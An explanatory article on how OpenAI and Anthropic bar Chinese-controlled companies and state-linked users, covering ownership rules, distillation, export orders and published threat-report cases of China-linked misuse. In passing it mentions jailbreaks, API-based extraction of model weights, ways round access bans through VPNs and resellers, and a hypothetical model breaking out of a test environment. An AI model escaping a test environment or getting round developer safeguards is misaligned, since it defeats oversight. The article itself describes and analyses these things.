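# Western AI developers' bans on Chinese-controlled companies and state-linked users

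## What does it mean to bar a company from an AI model?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are San Francisco companies that develop large language models. These programs take in text and produce text, and people use them to write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Neither company offers its models in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Both developers close accounts they link to the Chinese state, and both accuse Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, of using their models' outputs as training data without permission.

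The bans have commercial and political motives, but they also matter for safety. Chinese and American companies are building systems with similar dangers, and either side may at some point know something about those dangers that the other needs to know. What the bans forbid partly determines whether companies that bar and accuse one another can still share that information, and people use the word "ban" for several different things.

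### Three routes to a model

A customer can reach a commercial model in three ways. The simplest is an app, where a person opens an account, types a question and reads the reply. The second is an application programming interface, or API, through which the customer's own software sends text to the model and gets text back. Each request and its reply make one exchange. The customer identifies itself with a key (a secret string of characters) and pays by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than an English word. Businesses build their products on APIs. A script can send requests through an API day and night, so this is the natural route for collecting a model's outputs in bulk.

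The third route is through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and resells other companies' models. Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service, Google sells it through Vertex AI, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure.

A ban is possible because, on all three routes, the model stays on computers that the developer or the cloud provider controls, and only text travels to the customer. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as many Chinese developers do, cannot take them back from anyone who has downloaded them.

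The controls are mostly contractual. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer agrees to follow a usage policy and a separate policy on supported regions. Anthropic may suspend the account if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken either, without first getting a ruling from a court or an arbitrator. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API and treats all others as unsupported. The list includes Taiwan and Singapore but not mainland China or Hong Kong. Anyone who uses the API from an unsupported place, or offers access to it there, risks a block. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, using a payment method from an unsupported place also leads to a block. OpenAI's standard business agreement forbids customers to resell access to their accounts or trade in API keys, as proxy resellers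 do to supply people whom the developer does not serve.

These controls are weaker when a customer reaches the model through a cloud provider. A customer who uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock accepts a version of Anthropic's terms, including its supported regions, which is published in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. But AWS's *Request access to models* explains that the first call to the model counts as acceptance. The form that most new Claude customers fill in has fields for the company's name, website, industry, intended users and intended use, but none for its owners, and customers get access as soon as they submit it. The developer may also know less about how customers then use the model. In its terms for Google's Vertex, Anthropic (2024) stated that it received data on how much a customer used Claude but had no access to the prompts or replies.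 It could require Google to suspend a customer, but it would have had to decide based on usage volumes and whatever the customer told it when asked.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The technique itself is legitimate. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google distils its larger Gemini models into the fast, cheap Gemini Flash series, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which the teacher's owner forbids.

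Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. They worked at Google on models that classify images and speech. Such a model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible label $i$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. In the paper's example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives nearly all the probability to "BMW", but it also rates "garbage truck" as far more likely than "carrot". This ranking of the wrong answers contains much of what the model has learned about which things resemble each other. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0 (invented figures). At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%, so small for the wrong answers that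 the gap between truck and carrot has almost no influence on training. At $T=5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%.

To distil, a developer runs teacher and student on the same examples at the same high temperature, and adjusts the student to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + w\,\big(-\log q^{*}_{c}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $q^{*}_{c}$ is the student's probability for the correct label $c$ at temperature 1. The first part trains the student to match all the teacher's probabilities, and the second trains it to choose the right answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small weight $w$ on the right answer. The factor $T^2$ compensates for a high temperature, which weakens the training signal from the first part by roughly that factor.

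On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when trained to match a bigger network's probabilities, and the bigger network made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the bigger network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

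A customer of Claude or ChatGPT cannot do this. A language model does compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, but it then picks one, and the customer receives only the text. (Some APIs have also returned the probabilities of a few top-ranked tokens, which is still a long way from the full set.) So the outsider trains on the written answers, with the loss that developers use for any other text:

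$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's reply, and $q$ is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. As Toner puts it to the senators, distillation in this form simply means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another.

For example, an outside developer might ask Claude how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45, and request the working. Claude replies that 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours and 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes, so the journey lasts 2 hours 35 minutes. The developer checks the arithmetic and stores the exchange as one training item, with the question as the input and the reply as the target. During training, the student (the model being trained) receives the question and the reply as far as "16:10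 to 16:45 is", and must predict what follows. If it gives "35" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is about 1.6; once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Claude, the teacher, may have given 97% to "35" and most of the rest to "thirty-five", but the developer can't see these probabilities. The step-by-step working, which developers call a reasoning trace, is more useful than the final figure because it trains the student in a method that also works for other timetables.

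Each reply is in effect one draw from the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over many draws, the outsider's loss is equivalent to the first part of the 2015 formula at temperature 1. An outsider can therefore make up for the missing probabilities by collecting many replies, which is one reason the number of exchanges matters in any allegation of copying.

None of this amounts to stealing the model. Toner insists that distillation works only as one part of a larger training process, letting a developer speed up or skip some stages without taking the original model's weights. Other techniques do target the weights through an API. *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, Lu's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who recovered one complete layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

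### Exclusion, removal and disputes over outputs

A developer can refuse a customer because of who it is, what it did, or what it made from the model's outputs. Anthropic's terms cover these reasons in separate clauses, but people tend to conflate them in public debate.

A developer can exclude users because of who they are or remove them because of what they do. Anthropic's supported-regions policy would bar a payroll firm in Shanghai that wanted Claude only to translate holiday notices, and Anthropic would not have to show that the firm had done anything wrong. A user in Ohio who writes malware with Claude breaks the usage policy and can lose the account, regardless of nationality. A developer may act against state-linked users, meaning account holders it believes work for a government, because of that link, their conduct or both.

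A dispute over outputs is odder, because the customer owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign the text of the replies to the customer but forbid the customer to train a competing model on it. A start-up in Paris that built a rival chatbot from Claude's replies would break the contract even if its location and prompts were acceptable. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* draws the line at competition: customers may train a tool that sorts reviews by sentiment or summarises documents, but not a general-purpose chatbot. However, the page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which, read literally, would rule out the sentiment tool too. Anthropic's business reason is that customers should not use its investment to build its competitors. Its safety reason is that the new model may lack Claude's safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse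 dangerous requests, and that Anthropic cannot monitor how anyone uses it.

A developer needs different evidence for exclusion, removal and a dispute over outputs. To exclude a company, it needs an address or a share register. To remove a user, it needs the prompts, or at least the pattern of use. To dispute the use of its outputs, it needs some grounds for thinking that the text was used to train a rival model, which usually happens on computers it cannot inspect. A single case can involve all three, for instance if a Chinese laboratory opened accounts under false names, used them in breach of the usage policy and trained a model on the replies. Unlike exclusion, an allegation of copying accuses the particular company of misconduct, so people in Beijing or Hangzhou would probably see the two quite differently.

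### What safety contact would consist of

These bans concern the relationship between a seller and a customer. Company-level safety contact, by contrast, is direct communication between developers about risks, incidents, tests or safety methods. It does not include talks between governments or academics, even if company staff attend.

Safety cooperation between AI developers can take quite ordinary forms. A developer that finds one of its models breaking out of a test environment through a flaw in widely used software might phone a rival that runs the same software to warn it. Two companies might put their models through the same test of whether they help a novice make a pathogen, and look into why the scores differ. Developers can also share safety methods. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which announced the ownership rule, now links to an example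 from 2026. It is a proposal with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American companies, and other unnamed partners for a common scale to score the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

Such contact need not give away much of commercial value. Toner argued that the information of most public interest, such as test results and a developer's reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient, overlaps very little with trade secrets. Toner meant disclosure to the American public, government and auditors, not to Chinese rivals, and scores on bioweapons or cyberattacks would be more sensitive to share abroad, but the point about trade secrets seems to apply here too. A company can also give or receive a warning without holding an account, so a refusal to sell does not by itself prevent such contact.

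### Access from China before September 2025

Lu recounts that mainland China and Hong Kong were missing from OpenAI's list when ChatGPT came out in 2022. In February 2023, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites, Chinese regulators told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public. In practice, developers in China could often call OpenAI's API without even a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location), though the connection sometimes failed. Others used a VPN or paid an intermediary to reroute their requests.

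In mid-2024, OpenAI began enforcing its existing policy against access from unsupported regions. It sent notices to developers in mainland China and Hong Kong, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman who confirmed on 25 June that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from these regions. The block took effect on 9 July, a date confirmed by *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. OpenAI did not explain the timing. Lu suggests that it may have been anticipating American regulation, or worried about hackers or about Chinese developers using its outputs to improve their own models.

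Chinese rivals went after the stranded customers the same day:

| Company | Offer in June and July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 50 million free tokens, extra tokens to match a customer's former use of OpenAI, free migration tools and free fine-tuning |
| Zhipu AI | 150 million free tokens |
| Tencent Cloud | 100 million free tokens for new users |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 22 million free tokens |
| 01.AI | a replacement service at half price |

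The details of Baidu's and 01.AI's offers come from Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*, Tencent's from Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*, and the rest from Lu. It is unclear how much the block hurt. Developers and users who spoke to Global Times generally expected little effect on the domestic industry. Lu draws the opposite conclusion from the same customers' behaviour, since people who had put up with VPNs, middlemen and dropped connections evidently thought OpenAI's models were worth the trouble.

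Eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports Microsoft's statement that these customers would keep access through computers outside the country and that OpenAI made its own decisions. Microsoft had published a guide to switching to Azure on the day the notices went out. For more than three months, individual developers on the mainland whom OpenAI refused to serve could still buy its models from Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft cut off those developers from 21 October 2024, citing regulatory requirements, but kept its business customers, according to Liu in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*.

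Anthropic had its own regional limit by March 2024, when it wrote one into the Vertex terms. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that just before the ownership rule, companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not buy Claude, though some people in China reached it by VPN. Because the limit was based on location, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, a supported country, could sign up, pay with a local card and pass every location check. Anthropic said that Chinese companies were using subsidiaries abroad this way.

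## Which companies are barred, and how does the ownership rule work?

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic banned companies from using its products if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not sell those products, wherever the companies operate. The written rule no longer lets companies in those places get access through foreign subsidiaries. It also covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

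The change took effect immediately and applied to both direct customers and customers of cloud providers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The article, which draws on the Financial Times, lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as groups the rule could affect.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the cost

Anthropic's main argument is that a company under Chinese control may receive an order under Chinese law to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and would struggle to refuse. Anthropic also fears that such companies would use Claude to build products that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence agencies, or would distil Claude to improve their own models. Finally, it argues that Claude could help Chinese companies compete worldwide with "trusted technology companies" from the United States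 and its allies.

These reasons apply to different companies. Compelled data sharing is a worry with, for example, a Chinese-owned maker of hospital software, which holds patients' records but will never train a large language model. Distillation is a worry with the few groups that do train such models. The competition argument would apply to any successful Chinese technology company, even one that had never broken a rule. An ownership test covers all of them, so Anthropic does not have to work out which worry applies to which customer.

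The rule also fits Anthropic's policy advocacy. In announcing it, the company repeated its call for strong export controls, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure repeated in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The executive also accepted that competitors would pick up some of the business. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). At that pace, a loss of $300 million a year would be about 1% of revenue.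 But Anthropic was much smaller when the executive spoke, so the expected loss was a larger share of its revenue then.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who spent 15 years at international firms in China, expected only a modest commercial effect because Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. But if the executive's figure was roughly right, quite a few Chinese-owned companies had been paying for Claude.

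### What the terms now cover

Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy lists the countries and territories it supports, and all others are unsupported. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, names China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the places not on the list. The ownership rule therefore also bars firms such as a Lisbon trading company with a Venezuelan parent, though it doesn't seem to have been written with them in mind.

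Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) summarises the current policy. The policy bars anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and those companies' employees, even if they work in a supported country. It also bars companies anywhere in which people or organisations from unsupported regions directly or indirectly hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) paraphrases the same policy slightly differently, saying that a company is ineligible if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there own a majority of it or control it.

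Both summaries count people as owners, whereas the numerical test from September 2025 counted only companies. This change affects anyone who holds shares in their own name.

Location is a separate test, and a company with no Chinese shareholders can still fail it. The American banks Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong staff from Claude in April and June 2026, based on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms (Lo, 2026, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, South China Morning Post).

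### The update of November 2026

Anthropic's ownership test was already 14 months old in November 2026, when several news outlets reported that the company was about to impose a new ban on Russian and Chinese companies. They were reacting to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and effective from 12 November. The Russian business daily Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) presented majority control as the key change, although it added that Anthropic's documents described a clarification of existing rules. Meduza compared the Supported Regions page with the version dated 12 May 2026 and found the two identical.

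Most of the update is unrelated to regional restrictions. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, and this time it mainly added examples for the longer, more independent tasks Claude now carries out. It combined its scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, after seeing state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run such accounts and sites. It also specified that customers may not use Claude to build guidance and control software for weapons, and prohibited sustained and needless cruelty towards its models.

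Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from getting access that breaches the Supported Regions Policy, and from acting to "facilitate, or provide others (including end users) with access" that does. So a consultancy in London that lends its login to a client in Shenzhen itself breaks the policy, even though its own address and owners are acceptable. The policy also prohibits unauthorised resale and services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. It covers customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers too.

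The same list forbids users to train any AI model, competing or not, on Claude's outputs without Anthropic's authorisation.

### Five invented companies

The terms are easiest to understand through examples. The companies below are invented, and each would use Claude from a supported country.

| Company | Barred? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore firm in which a Shenzhen parent holds 51% | Yes | The majority stake |
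| The same firm after the parent cuts its stake to 49% | Unclear | Whether the parent still has control by other means |
| A Singapore firm in which three unrelated Chinese companies hold 20% each | Probably | Whether Anthropic adds the stakes together |
| A firm 60% held by a holding company, in which a Chinese parent holds 60% | Almost certainly | Whether "indirectly" follows control or multiplies the stakes |
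| A Berlin firm whose sole owner is a Chinese citizen living in Berlin | Probably not | Whether residence or nationality counts |

Anthropic wrote the rule for firms like the one with the 51% parent, and the firm's Singapore address, staff and bank card make no difference. If the parent sells two percentage points, taking its stake down to 49%, the firm passes the numerical test but may still fail the wider test of control. If a single Singaporean entrepreneur owns the other 51% and runs the business, the Shenzhen parent probably doesn't control it. But the parent is still in charge if that 51% is scattered among hundreds of small shareholders, or if the parent's shares carry extra votes or let it appoint most of the board.

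Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the summaries by Meduza and EconoTimes define control, so a company cannot treat 49% ownership as safe. The 50% test follows the word "includes" in the announcement, and Anthropic states in its business contract that "including" is "not limiting", so the test looks like an example of control and not the whole definition. The same applies to a joint venture split 50-50, since the test requires more than half.

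If three Chinese companies each own 20% of a business, none has a majority, but together they hold 60%. The announcement refers to "companies" in the plural, and both summaries refer to "people or organizations", so the rule most naturally means that their stakes are added together. The rule's purpose is a weaker guide than its wording. Three unrelated investors may not act together, and a shareholder with 20% usually can't order the managers to hand over data, but Chinese authorities could put pressure on all three at once.

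The case with two layers depends on arithmetic. The Chinese parent's economic share of the subsidiary is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36,$$

or 36%, which is below the threshold. But the parent can appoint the holding company's board, and that board can appoint the subsidiary's, so the parent has control at both steps. Multiplication would also make the rule trivial to evade. A chain of four companies, each holding 51% of the next, would leave the parent with an economic share of about 7% ($0.51^4$) in the last company and full command of it. Since Anthropic's stated concern is control, it would almost certainly bar the subsidiary.

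The US Treasury has settled the same two questions in its 50% rule for sanctions. The rule adds together the stakes of several sanctioned owners, and it counts a majority stake in full at each step down a chain of companies. The threshold is 50% or more, so the rule would also cover an evenly split joint venture. Anthropic may well have borrowed the general idea, but nothing obliges it to follow the Treasury's method, and its contract deals with sanctions in a separate clause.

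The founder in Berlin is the hardest case. In September 2025 the numerical test counted only shares held by companies, so it excluded the founder's personal holding. Now that the policy counts people, the answer depends on whether it links them to an unsupported region by residence or nationality. EconoTimes refers to people "there", which suggests residence, so the shares of a founder living in Berlin would not count. Meduza refers to people "from" such regions, which could also mean nationality. Residence seems the better reading, because the rest of the policy is based on locations, registrations and headquarters. But if the founder moved back to Shanghai and ran the firm from there, it would become a company under control from China even if its ownership stayed the same.

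EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after identity checks on a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs.

These ambiguities mostly favour Anthropic. It can ask a business customer for information to verify its identity and its use of Claude, and may suspend the account while they resolve a dispute. If the Singapore firm argued that 49% was not control, it could take the dispute to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, who would apply Californian law. But either side may also end the contract for convenience, and Anthropic has to give only 30 days' notice, so the firm could lose access to Claude even if it won the arbitration.

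### Was it the first ban of its kind?

Cook called the rule the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company, and The Decoder also treated it as a first. The claim seems right if "of this kind" means a ban based on ownership. OpenAI had blocked API traffic from mainland China and Hong Kong more than a year earlier, but it did so by location. Cook's claim would also hold if another developer had turned down Chinese-owned customers without announcing a policy, since it covers only formal, public bans.

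OpenAI's list of supported countries would not exclude the Singapore firm with the Shenzhen parent, since Singapore is on it, though OpenAI could still refuse the firm for another reason. EconoTimes compared the two companies' rules in November 2026 and described an ownership test only at Anthropic. In its latest change, OpenAI reviews outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, starting 20 November 2026. These include routers, which pass a customer's request to one of several developers' models. The platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

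Google also restricts its Gemini API by region and does not support it in mainland China. Microsoft has been the most permissive of the four towards Chinese business. In October 2024 it cut off individual developers on the mainland but not companies, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's test, which excludes companies because of their Chinese owners.

These differences limit what Anthropic's rule can achieve alone. A barred subsidiary may be able to buy a strong American model for translation or programming from a competitor. Anthropic can act alone against the copying of Claude, but its rule can keep advanced AI from Chinese-owned firms only to the extent that other developers adopt something similar.

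### A company's rule and a government's order

American law did not require Anthropic to adopt the ownership rule. In the documents for its planned share offering, summarised in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that future orders, laws or regulations could restrict it from serving customers linked to China. This warning would make little sense if a general legal ban already existed. The law does bar some customers, and the business contract covers them in its clause on exports and sanctions. Anthropic itself chose to exclude the rest, and it can change that rule, normally with 30 days' notice.

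On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Lo describes the order as an export control directive from the Commerce Department, which cited national security and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic employees without American citizenship.

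Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The idea comes from cases such as a foreign engineer who reads restricted blueprints in a Californian laboratory and takes the knowledge home. If the rule were applied to a commercial chatbot, the seller would need to know every user's citizenship.

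*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans, and called the order disproportionate. With 90 minutes to comply, Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to tell citizens from foreigners. It later announced that Fable 5 would return globally on 1 July, a little under three weeks after the order.

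Unlike the ownership rule, which excludes companies based on who owns them, the order excluded people based on their nationality. A Canadian researcher at Anthropic's office could use Claude under the ownership rule but could not use Fable 5 under the order. An American citizen who works in Singapore for the firm with the Shenzhen parent meets the order's nationality requirement, but the ownership rule excludes the employer. The order also affected companies in allied countries, which Anthropic's September 2025 announcement had treated as being on the same side as the United States.

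The distinction matters when a Chinese company asks for an exception. Anthropic can waive its own rule, for example to let a Chinese developer's safety team test Claude under supervision. It can't waive an export control, though it can apply for a licence where the law provides for one. A Chinese company that objects to the ownership rule is disagreeing with Anthropic, whereas both companies would have had the same complaint about the June order.

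### Is ownership a good guide to risk?

One objection to the rule is that a customer's ownership reveals little about how it will use Claude. The rule would exclude a Portuguese hotel chain owned by a Shanghai group, even if the chain only wanted Claude to answer guests' emails. It would also admit a California start-up with no Chinese shareholders whose owner resells access to a laboratory in Beijing. The resale breaks Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic has to find it by monitoring the account, because the ownership test won't reveal it. Anyone who collects outputs for distillation needs working accounts, and those can belong to people whose paperwork is in order. Chinese companies reportedly kept using Claude through workarounds, including subsidiaries abroad, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

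Anthropic replies in its announcement that companies under Chinese control find it difficult to resist legal demands "regardless of where they operate or of the personal preferences of the individuals" who work there. This does not accuse the hotel chain's managers of anything. On this view, good conduct so far is weak evidence because the danger is a future order. Anthropic does not name the laws it has in mind, but the usual example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

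The reply is strongest where the parent could get something valuable through the subsidiary. A Chinese AI developer could tell its Singapore branch to collect Claude's replies for training, and the staff there could comply without being dishonest. Monitoring customers' conduct may be a poor substitute for the ownership rule, especially when the customer comes through a cloud provider and Anthropic sees little of the traffic. The argument is much weaker for the hotel chain. An intelligence service might want the guests' data, but the Shanghai parent could demand that data whether or not the chain uses Claude.

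The compulsion argument doesn't lead to a line at 50% either. A parent with 49% and the right to appoint the chief executive can pass on an order from Beijing about as easily as one with 51%. A law that binds citizens as well as organisations may also reach the founder in Berlin, particularly one with family in China, yet Anthropic's terms probably allow that founder in. Excluding people by nationality would extend the compulsion argument to such cases, but it would also punish emigrants for a government they may have chosen to leave. A clerk can usually apply Anthropic's ownership test from a company's records, but the test excludes some harmless customers and admits some risky ones.

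## How do developers identify and remove users linked to the Chinese state?

Developers have to identify state-linked users mainly from what they type and from traces that their accounts share with other accounts. This is because users in mainland China have usually hidden their location, and although Anthropic can check a company's owners in a register, no register shows that the person behind an account works for a police bureau. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators for this work and publish some of their findings in threat reports. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence because the developers hold the prompts.

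### From a signal to a published case

An investigation starts with a signal, which may be a tip or an automated filter flagging prompts about malware or a dangerous virus. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Meta with the lead to a Chinese influence campaign that argued both sides of the American tariff debate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits OpenAI with a tip about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. A signal is only a reason to examine an account more closely. State-linked users often ask for a translation or a corrected script, as millions of other people do, and the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts such requests in a "gray zone".

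Investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation by comparing registration details, hours of use, IP addresses and reused text. They can easily link unrelated accounts or miss related ones. In one Chinese case, Anthropic found that two sets of accounts used the same commercial VPN exit node (the computer through which a VPN's traffic reaches the internet), but strangers also share such nodes. In another investigation, activity that could have looked like one user's came from a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

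Attribution, the judgement about who is behind the accounts, is the hardest step. Typical clues are prompts in Simplified Chinese, activity during mainland office hours and the use of a VPN, all of which fit a vast number of innocent people. Suppose that one in 10,000 Chinese-language accounts belongs to a state operative, and that a certain pattern of language and hours appears in 90% of operatives' accounts and 1% of the rest (invented figures). The probability that an account with this pattern belongs to an operative is

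$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009,$$

or under 1%. Rare clues are far more informative. If an internal police template turned up in half of the operatives' accounts and in one in a million others, the same calculation would give about 98%. In one 2025 case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages (deceptive emails meant to steal passwords or plant malware).

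A user's own statements do not prove a link to the Chinese state. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this. A salesperson may also exaggerate a product's government backing. OpenAI sometimes declines to say who is behind accounts, as it did with Korean-language accounts whose habits matched public descriptions of North Korean hackers.

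A ban closes the accounts the developer has found, but some users come back, and the ban can't undo what they have already made. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-interception system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the ban did not shut the system down because it runs a local model on local computers.

The developer may also notify governments and other companies, typically sharing indicators such as the internet addresses, domain names and account handles an operation used. Other companies can compare these with their own records, which is about the closest the process comes to an independent test. Developers rarely report what governments did with the information.

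Developers publish only some of their cases. Anthropic describes those it publishes as the most notable and novel rather than typical, and OpenAI called its October 2025 findings on China a "limited snapshot". Published cases can show that a kind of misuse occurs, but not how common it is.

### OpenAI's China-linked cases

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for tools that monitor social media. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) says only that the accounts "likely originated in China", and it also notes that the tools ran on other companies' models. OpenAI later added that the operators claimed to be designing one of the tools for Chinese security forces.

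Most of the later cases appear below. The 2026 entries come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.

| Report | What the users asked for | What the model did | OpenAI's attribution | Effect OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Social media comments, including attacks on a Taiwanese game about resisting the Communist Party | Wrote them | "Likely China-origin" | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos, a figure OpenAI distrusted |
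| June 2025 | Translations of messages offering people money for information | Translated them | "Likely China-origin" | Apparently few replies |
| June 2025 | Help with network-scanning scripts, and research on US military communications | Helped with scripts and technical problems | Groups "publicly attributed" to the PRC | No new capabilities |
| October 2025 | Plans for a social media "probe" and a system to give warning of Uyghurs' travel; research on government critics | Gave only public information about the critics; OpenAI does not describe its replies on the plans | "Apparently linked to PRC government entities" | No confirmation that anyone used either system |
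| October 2025 | Phishing emails and help with malware | Wrote emails and helped with code | Consistent with serving "PRC intelligence requirements" | Faster work, no new capabilities |
| October 2025 | Posts against the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists | Wrote them | "Potentially affiliated" with a Chinese operation | Little or no engagement |
| February 2026 | Emails inviting US officials and analysts to paid consultations | Wrote them | "Likely originated in China" | No evidence of replies |
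| February 2026 | A plan to discredit a Japanese politician; edits to reports on influence operations | Refused to plan; edited reports | "Associated with Chinese law enforcement" | Little engagement with that campaign; possible harm to dissidents |
| June 2026 | Posts blaming data centres for electricity prices; insults against a dissident | Wrote the posts; refused to write personal attacks | Probably a private firm working for provincial governments | Little or no engagement |
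| June 2026 | Cartoons and comments against US tariffs; a concept for a monitoring system | Made the cartoons; advised on storing data but not on collecting it | "Could not establish" the precise affiliation | Little or no engagement |

In several of these cases, OpenAI claims only that the activity came from China, not that the Chinese state ordered it. In October 2025 it did see links to government bodies, but it described the use as apparently individual rather than institutional. A civil servant trying ChatGPT for a work proposal does not show that the ministry has adopted it.

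OpenAI's finding that its models gave hackers no new capabilities is plausible, since the users mostly wanted better English and quicker debugging. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, and the full conversations are not public.

The Japanese case provides the best evidence. In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included fake social media accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

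The status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, mostly from late October and alongside memes about Takaichi. Few people use such a phrase by chance, so the match strongly suggests that the user knew about a real operation, but it doesn't show who employed them. OpenAI's evidence on that point was the content of the user's other reports and a website they described, which OpenAI had already tied to a long-running influence network called Spamouflage. In 2023, Meta had attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

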